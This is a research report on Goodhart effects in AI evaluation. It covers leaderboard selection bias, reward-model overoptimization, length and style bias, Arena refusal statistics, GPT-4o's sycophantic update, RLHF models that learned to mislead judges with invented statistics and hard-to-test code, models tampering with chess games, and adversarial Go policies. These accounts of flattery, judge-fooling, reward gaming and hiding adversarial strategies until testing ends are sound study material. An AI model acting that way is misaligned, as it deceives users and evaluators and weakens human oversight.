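Developers also select among whole systems. On *Chatbot Arena*, a company can test several unreleased variants of a model and then publish one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of providers did this without disclosing it, and could retract scores they didn't like. At the extreme, it counted 27 private variants from one provider. The paper concludes that choosing the best score biases the ratings.

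According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the study began after the researchers noticed that their own open-weight model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer contests than proprietary models. They asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some providers were testing several variants privately. The researchers therefore had a stake in the ranking they criticised, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic of selection.

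If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had an independent, normally distributed error, the highest rating would be on average 2.0 standard errors above the truth. With 1,000 votes per variant, a model that wins half its contests would be published with a win rate of about 53.2% (own calculation).

LMArena, the site's operator, rejected the study's findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it notes that one model checkpoint received scores of 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22), but that the intervals overlap and the difference is within the expected noise. It adds that any provider may submit as many private variants as capacity allows, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more models.

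LMArena is right about the two scores, but picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. If ±27 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 28 Elo points from luck. Publishing the higher of two scores for the same checkpoint would add about 7 points on average (own calculation). The open invitation doesn't remove this bias, because a laboratory with one model can't choose among several.

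The operator's better argument, in a statement reported by the technology news site The Decoder, is that testing before release helps developers find the variant that people prefer. Variants do differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 14, the best-scoring of 27 will appear about 49 points above the average variant. About 33 of those points are real and 16 are luck (own calculation). Private testing then gives users a better model but also inflates its leaderboard rating.

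The study also criticises the removal of models from the site. The Decoder reports that 205 of 243 models were deactivated without explanation, compared with 47 officially marked as deprecated. Ratings depend on a network of comparisons, so removing models that served as reference points can distort the rankings of the rest.

The operator has since tightened its rules. By September 2025, LMArena was recording all changes to its rating method in a public log. The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy requires a model with a pre-release score to become public within two weeks (Arena, 2026). The provider must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the tested one. If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it has been re-evaluated. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, also requires at least 30 days of access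 to the model.

These conditions stop a developer from testing one model and releasing another, but she can still test 27 variants and release the luckiest unchanged. The direct remedy is to rate the chosen model only on votes cast after she has chosen it, because the earlier luck doesn't carry over. Pooling the old votes with an equal number of new ones would halve the inflation in its rating (own calculation).

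### Judging outputs unlike any seen before

New votes show whether a winner was just lucky, but they don't help if the judge is consistently wrong about unusual outputs. This error is extremal Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of it, model insufficiency and a change in regime.

In model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy is a simplified version of it. Suppose the true value of an answer that is x hundred words long is x − 0.1x², and a developer fits a straight line to answers of up to 200 words. The best line through zero is 0.85x, which is off by at most 0.1 in that range. The line predicts a value of 10.2 for an answer of 1,200 words, while the true value is −2.4 (own calculation). The curve was present in the original data, but it was too slight to matter until selection favoured longer answers.

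In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind-speed instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. In the watch case, if the product has five real features, each claim up to the fifth can inform the customer, but every claim after that has to be invented. The developer can't learn this from pitches with five or fewer claims, however many she collects, so she needs examples with six or more. With model insufficiency, more precise data from the ordinary range could in principle be enough.

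A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how badly optimising a proxy can turn out even when the proxy correlates well with the true goal. They generated 100,000 simple recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The proxy was an estimate of the user's satisfaction that assumed too little drift, and its correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. The algorithm that scored best on the proxy achieved a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this toy model compelling evidence about real systems. They note that the proxy's errors looked heavy-tailed, so in practice luck and extrapolation can be hard to tell apart.

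### Reward-model experiments from 2022

The classic measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judge. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 family against the proxies, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

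The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held in a new run up to n = 60,000.

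For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak were at n = 1,000, a developer would have to draw about 50 billion outputs per prompt to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak (own calculation), but it can reach that point much more easily because the divergence keeps growing with further training steps.

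Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the loss captured by α mostly to regressional Goodhart and the decline captured by β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They reason that normally distributed noise alone can't make the gold score fall. They acknowledge that other kinds of noise could, and the later results on heavy tails show how. So the curves by themselves don't establish which variant caused the decline.

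The distinction matters for the remedy. Gao and colleagues calculate what happens if developers collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model in each of k rounds. If each round covers a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the fresh data. It offsets the decline due to β but does not change the loss captured by α. The experiment treats the gold model's verdicts as the truth, so it does not measure the additional error from any difference between what a human judge picks and what people actually want.

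### What the 2026 studies revise

The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues repeated them with newer models: a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log C,\; K)}$$

where C is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log C, the data can't support any further gain.

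Because of the logarithm, a small gain in true reward requires much more data. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the theoretical ceiling only from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations of true reward (own calculation from the bound). In the experiments, the square root of log C explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score when labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, plain log C fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

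Their theory also suggests that the true score need not eventually fall. One of their proofs uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, allowing more divergence eventually stops helping but never lowers the expected true reward (own inference), so limited data alone leads to a plateau. A decline requires a proxy that overrates some outputs, as real reward models do. The experiments selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed pool, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges and actual training to future work.

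Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data on tasks whose answers can be checked. The data contain 32 answers per prompt, and 13 reward models on five tasks give 65 combinations. The answers with scores in the top eighth did worse than the average answer in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. For three others, any selection was worse than picking at random, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The model that lost 7.6 points has 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can fail this way too.

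On the six bad combinations, capping n raised correctness by 9.2 points compared with always using n = 32, when the caps were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. The reward model's accuracy in the top ranks was a good predictor of where a cap would help, but its ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good.

Not every reward model, therefore, shows the rise and fall of 2022 at ordinary levels of selection. But the two studies cover different ranges. Best-of-32 corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 2.5, against about 10 in the longest best-of-n run by Gao and colleagues (own calculation). Gui and colleagues stress that testing on a pool of outputs cannot rule out a decline when selecting from a larger pool. If the judge is wrong only about the top 0.1% of outputs, best-of-32 selects one of them about 3% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time (own calculation).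 A developer who tests best-of-32 but deploys best-of-1,000 would therefore rarely see in testing the misjudged outputs that her users would receive most of the time.

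## Causal Goodhart: traits that win without serving the goal

Longer answers often win comparisons because they contain more useful material. A developer who notices this can train a model to write longer answers, but the extra words may add nothing useful, and length then stops being a sign of quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, in which someone intervenes to raise a proxy and the intervention itself changes how the proxy relates to the goal.

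In causal Goodhart, the correlation between the proxy and the goal is real until training acts on it, whereas in regressional Goodhart the proxy contains errors from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using wind speed to plan windmills. The measurements may be perfectly accurate, but enough windmills in one area will change the wind there.

### Three ways to make an answer longer

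Suppose a hurried judge always picks the longer of two answers. This works fairly well as long as nobody tries to write long answers. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where a developer could intervene.

Length and helpfulness can share a cause, such as the number of relevant points an answer covers. If the developer trains the model to cover ten points every time, its answers become both longer and more helpful. But the remaining differences in length then come mostly from wording, so the developer can no longer find the more helpful answers, and use them to improve the model further, by picking the longer ones.

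The developer can also act on an intermediary that helpfulness causes and that in turn causes length, such as the number of steps in an answer. An answer that solves a problem has steps to explain, which make it longer. A model trained to write ten steps every time will produce long answers whether or not it has a solution. Length is then no longer evidence of helpfulness, which may not have changed.

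Finally, the developer can manipulate the metric directly, for example by training the model to repeat itself to make its answers longer. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn.

One can't tell these interventions from honest selection by the win rate alone. Suppose half of a model's answers are thorough, and 80% of the thorough answers are long, compared with 20% of the others. One developer draws several answers and keeps a long one. Another pads every answer until it is long. If answers of equal length tie and a tie counts as half a win, both developers have a 75% win rate against the original model before the hurried judge. But the first developer's answers are thorough 80% of the time, and the second's 50% (own calculation).

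Training can resemble either case. The exact optimum under a KL penalty only changes how often the model produces each of its existing outputs, so in this example 80% of the long answers would still be thorough. But real training changes the model's weights, and a model that has learned to write at length may do so even when it has nothing to add (own inference). Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of a higher win rate comes from padding.

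### Length and formatting

A clean way to test the effect of length is to change only how much detail a model is asked to give. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions either with as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible while keeping all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. The model's knowledge was the same each time, although some of the added detail may have been useful.

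To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's picks:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\gamma_x)}}$$

Here θ is the model's own advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, lengthening an answer that is already much longer has little further effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

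With this correction, the scores for the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also changed the order of models on the leaderboard. A version of Mistral from the company Snorkel, which submitted the best of 16 answers, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, and its answers were nearly twice as long. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%. Open-source models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback fell furthest in rank, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that such models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

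It is less clear whether the correction restored the link to quality. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena is also based on people's votes, which may favour length for the same reasons, and Dubois and colleagues call it only a "silver standard". Their evidence suggests that the correction brings a model's verdicts closer to people's. This is useful, but it doesn't show that either follows quality.

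A developer can game the length correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

People's votes also favoured length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages as features in the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, so 20 extra words matter more when both answers are short. The regression estimates a strength for each language model and a coefficient for each feature.

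Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature by its standard deviation, a model with a one-standard-deviation advantage in length beats an equally strong model 56% of the time, and a model with the same advantage in lists does so 51% of the time (own calculation). Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists probably comes from longer answers containing more of them.

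Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. Explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and a regression that removes the effect of length would then also remove some real quality. A model's style-controlled rating is best read as an estimate of how it would do if every model wrote in the same style, and the estimate depends on which features the regression includes. The Interconnects commentary *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes GPT-4o mini's wins over Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests, which the four style features don't cover.

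Tone also affects which answers win. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, had a language model classify the tone of answers on the site, and added tone and the number of emojis to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that users get these answers when they ask the model to make fun of them. A correction that treats tone as mere style would be wrong in such cases, because the user asked for that tone.

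### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In an announcement that Willison quotes, it advertised an LMArena Elo rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Maverick that people could download was a different version, without the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

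LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Llama 4. It said Meta should have made clear that this model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. AINews reports that when LMArena tested the released version, several older models scored higher, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many variants. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

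The opponents here were rival developers' models and the judges were people, so this is a true win rate. The sharp drop from the tuned version to the released one fits causal Goodhart well. Arena's regression supports this reading, since the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking once the analysis controlled for formatting, tone and emojis. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the two versions may have differed in more than style, and a developer who can choose among private variants also benefits from luck. The harm was modest and fell mainly on people who chose the released model because of the tuned version's rating.

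### Fewer refusals

More can go wrong when the losing trait is a safeguard. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena contests in which each model gave a single answer. Pasch trained a language model on 3,500 hand-labelled answers, then used it to sort the contest answers into five types. It agreed with the hand labels 88% of the time. An ethical refusal declines a request as harmful or inappropriate, and a technical refusal declines it because the model lacks some ability or information. A disclaimer mentions either kind of concern but still attempts an answer.

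Pasch's "win rate" counts only outright wins. The last column counts ties as half (own calculation).

| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52.0% |
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

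An ethical refusal won outright only 4% of the time against a normal answer. The gap remains in a regression that adjusts for the two models involved, the length of both answers, and how closely each answer matched the prompt's topic. In that regression, an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and raises the chance of losing by 32. Together, these effects lower the win rate by about 35 points (own calculation).

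Users had good reason to vote against many of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content, didn't flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. The unflagged prompts included requests for lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Training a model to refuse such prompts less often would improve it. Ethical refusals won more often on flagged prompts, at 33.5% against 26% (own calculation), but they still lost far more often than they won. Some of the increase in win rate may come from contests in which both models refused and the user declared a tie (own inference).

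Voters therefore penalise justified refusals as well as unjustified ones, and a model trained on their votes would learn to avoid both. The voter is usually the person who made the request. If she asks for instructions for something illegal, the people it would harm have no vote, like the rival shop in the earlier example.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studies how refusals affect whether users send another message, which votes don't show, and notes that Pasch makes no causal adjustment. Because language models draw their outputs at random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compares what users do next in the two cases. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that gave precise estimates, seven showed a significant drop in the share of users who sent another message after a refusal, from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o to 17.4 for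 the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect.

This design has no opponent, so refusals can drive users away even without a rival's answer alongside. But continued use is also an imperfect proxy for satisfaction. In one dataset, refusals seemed to increase continued use, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying their requests.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), which did not involve a rival model, found that participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers, which contain invented information, than with refusals, though they liked genuine answers best. If voters feel the same way, a model that refuses when it lacks the answer will lose to one that invents an answer. When refusals were infrequent, explaining the reason for them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

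Better wording can reduce the penalty for refusing without changing what the model withholds. Pasch found that ethical refusals won 9 percentage points more often when they were one standard deviation longer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants rate responses. Partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. These remedies make good refusals more competitive but don't change the metric.

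The choice of judge affects the metric. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language model judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users do, with no such gap for technical refusals. Training on a model's verdicts would therefore penalise ethical refusals less than training on users' verdicts. Whether that brings the score closer to the intended objective depends on which refusals the judge rewards. A judge that rewards all refusals would encourage needless ones.

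### Flattery

A vote can also reward an answer for making the user feel good. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

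The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving some users the new version and others the old one. Users seemed to like the new version, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

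A thumbs-up shows approval of a single answer, without comparing it to a rival. An A/B test compares the new version with the old one, although users don't see the two answers side by side. The comparison didn't help here, because the new version appears to have done well through the same flattery that made it worse. A larger test wouldn't have helped either, because it would reduce random error but not users' bias toward flattery.

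Satisfaction is the intermediary here. Good advice tends to leave people satisfied, and satisfied people give a thumbs-up, but flattery also satisfies people without giving them good advice. OpenAI published no figures for the A/B tests and changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update and added sycophancy tests to its release process. It didn't try to remove the effect of flattery from the ratings statistically, as style control does for length.

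### Convincing errors

Flattery is easy to notice, but training can also make errors harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which this happened, although nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception.

The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. The researchers trained both models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

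For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had found in a pilot study that people mostly check programs by writing a few simple tests. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, even if it failed harder ones.

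The judges were 35 experienced readers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, with ten minutes per program. They had good reason to try hard, since the readers earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Training raised the share of outputs that they approved in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely rose:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
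|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't depend on a change in which problems they solved. In the second row, the judges' error rate after training was above 50%, the rate expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

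This is intervention on an intermediary. A correct answer is usually easy to defend coherently, and judges use coherence as a sign of correctness. That was sensible before training, when the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and judges found its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, it backed a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

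The same thing happened with programs. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so the judges had to rely more on tests. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the judge and the earlier program did not, although the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%.

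Wen and colleagues considered whether the judges had become careless. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setup, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

The experiment measured simple approval, because the judges assessed one output at a time. But one of the reward models was trained on pairwise votes, and its results were about as bad as those of the one trained on individual verdicts. So the harm doesn't require an opponent, but a reward learned from votes between rival models can also produce it.

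Style control would probably help little, because it can only adjust for features that someone has thought of and can count. A well-made argument for a false answer looks much like one for a true answer. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their models it was not much better than guessing.

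Rewarding models for actual correctness did help. They gave more correct answers and misled the judges far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the original rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But rewarding correctness requires knowing the right answers, and developers often rely on human judgment because they don't know them. The experiment used tight time limits and small models that are now old, so its figures are a poor guide to how often current models mislead careful users.

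### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The judges in that experiment were trying to find the correct answer, and a persuasive model made that harder. Sometimes, though, the aim of training is to persuade. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which openly uses evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. It classes deception as manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. A score that counts only how many people a model persuades rewards rational persuasion and manipulation equally.

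*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest test of what happens to accuracy. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much the conversations changed people's opinions and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

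Training models specifically for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information. But where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically made the models' claims less accurate.

This again fits the intermediary structure. Sound evidence makes a case look well supported, and people change their minds based on how well supported it looks. A model can create the same impression with false claims if its listeners don't check them. The result doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that tries to pack in as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones, which would lower its accuracy as a side effect (own inference).

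No rival argued the other side in these conversations, and the outcome was a change in opinion instead of a win rate. The fact-checking measured the loss of accuracy but didn't adjust the persuasion score for it. A developer could include accuracy in the training reward, for example by rejecting any message with a false claim, but would then need a reliable way to check claims during training. Adjusting for message length or the number of claims wouldn't be enough, because neither measure distinguishes true claims from false ones.

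## Adversarial Goodhart: exploiting the opponent or the judge

A proxy can also fail because someone gains from its failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. A regulator relies on the proxy, and an agent with different goals acts in ways that break the link between the proxy and the regulator's goal. In AI training, the regulator is usually a developer or a leaderboard operator. The agent can be a person, a company or, more debatably, the model itself.

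### Hidden agendas and cobras

In what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, the agent has goals that the regulator doesn't know about, and makes a selection of its own before the regulator selects on the proxy. One form of this is Campbell's law, after Donald Campbell, who observed that people try to corrupt an indicator once social decisions depend on it. With M for the metric and G for the goal as before, R for the regulator and A for the agent:

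$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

X is the part of the regulator's score that is unrelated to her goal. The agent keeps only states where the product of G_A and X is high, so both are above average or both are below average.

Suppose a developer buys draft sales pitches from a contractor and keeps the ones customers prefer. She wants accurate pitches, but customers also reward flashy wording. The contractor wants the pitches to mention his own brand, so he sends her equal numbers of flashy drafts that mention it and dull drafts that don't. Half the drafts mention the brand, which might be the normal share, so she wouldn't notice a problem from the average over the whole batch. But if customers always prefer flashy drafts and she keeps the best of each four, her selection raises the share that mention the brand to 94% (own calculation).

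The cobra effect starts with an incentive. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Such a reward changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R, so the agent also wants a high score on the metric M_R. The breeders raised the score through a cause the authorities had overlooked, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects harder on the metric, which makes regressional or extremal Goodhart worse.

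Public leaderboards give companies an incentive to raise their ratings, because a high rating is good publicity. Tuning a special chat version to voters' taste, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick, resembles the normal cobra effect. Testing 27 private variants and publishing the one that happened to score highest would be the non-causal cobra effect (this report's classification).

### Does the model itself count as an adversary?

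Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where the model in training actively manipulates the proxy. They didn't expect to see this in their 2022 experiments because they considered their models too weak to do it, but they warned that their formulas might break down once models became capable of it. Their definition excludes the contractor and the cobra breeders.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how an adversary can appear even if nobody puts one there. Training searches a large space of possible models, and if that space is rich enough, it includes some that carry out adversarial strategies. The search can find these models if they score well. Such strategies are hard to detect early because they appear only once the search is powerful enough to find them, and because a capable adversary would have reason to wait until testing was over to act.

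Critics object that the category is too broad to be useful, and that it is defined by who changes the relationship between proxy and goal, whereas the other three variants are defined by how that relationship changes. For example, Manheim and Garrabrant class a teacher changing students' grades as causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but add in a footnote that it is a different case if the teacher is an agent, even though the grades are equally useless either way. They also say that adversarial agents work through the other three variants, so "adversarial" can't be an alternative to them.

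The win-rate setting answers the complaint about breadth fairly well. A contest has few participants, so one can ask who exploits whom, and the answer points to what needs fixing:

- The trained system exploits the opponent. The developer needs other opponents.
- The trained system exploits the judge. The developer needs a judge that is harder to fool.
- The developer games the contest, for instance by picking a weak baseline. The operator or the reader needs stricter rules of comparison.

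A system can exploit a judge simply by appearing to succeed from the judge's viewpoint. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Language-model judges have preferred empty answers to real ones, and reasoning models told to win at chess have tampered with the game instead of playing it. A critic trained in debates can also exploit its judge, as a later section discusses.

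The complaint about mixed definitions still stands, so it seems best to treat "adversarial" as a second label on top of a statistical or causal one. The label is useful because it helps us predict what happens after a repair. If a judge overrates long answers by accident, correcting for length solves that problem, unless something is searching for whatever the judge overrates, in which case the search moves to other errors. The best evidence for this comes from the game of Go.

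### An adversary trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the network it attacked plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

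KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo instead, as follows:

1. The adversary starts with a random network, so at first it knows nothing about Go.
2. It plays full games against KataGo under the normal rules and learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't come to imitate KataGo.
3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run that network on any position but has no access to the weights inside.
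4. Once it wins often enough, the experimenters replace KataGo with a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules used, that area did not count as KataGo's territory because of the scattered stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won 1.2% of the time. The rules are the judge here, and they worked as written, so the adversary exploited the opponent rather than the judge.

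Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained a new adversary against the protected version, it learned an entirely different method.

The new adversary plays poorly from the start, and KataGo soon takes a large lead. The adversary places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside. KataGo's network misjudges such rings, and typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring, often until one move before. Even someone who has played Go for only a few months might find the moves that save the ring.

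This adversary needed about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far beyond human strength. The adversary had trained with the ban on early passing in place, but this KataGo played without it. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the right move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

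### A 97% win rate from a novice

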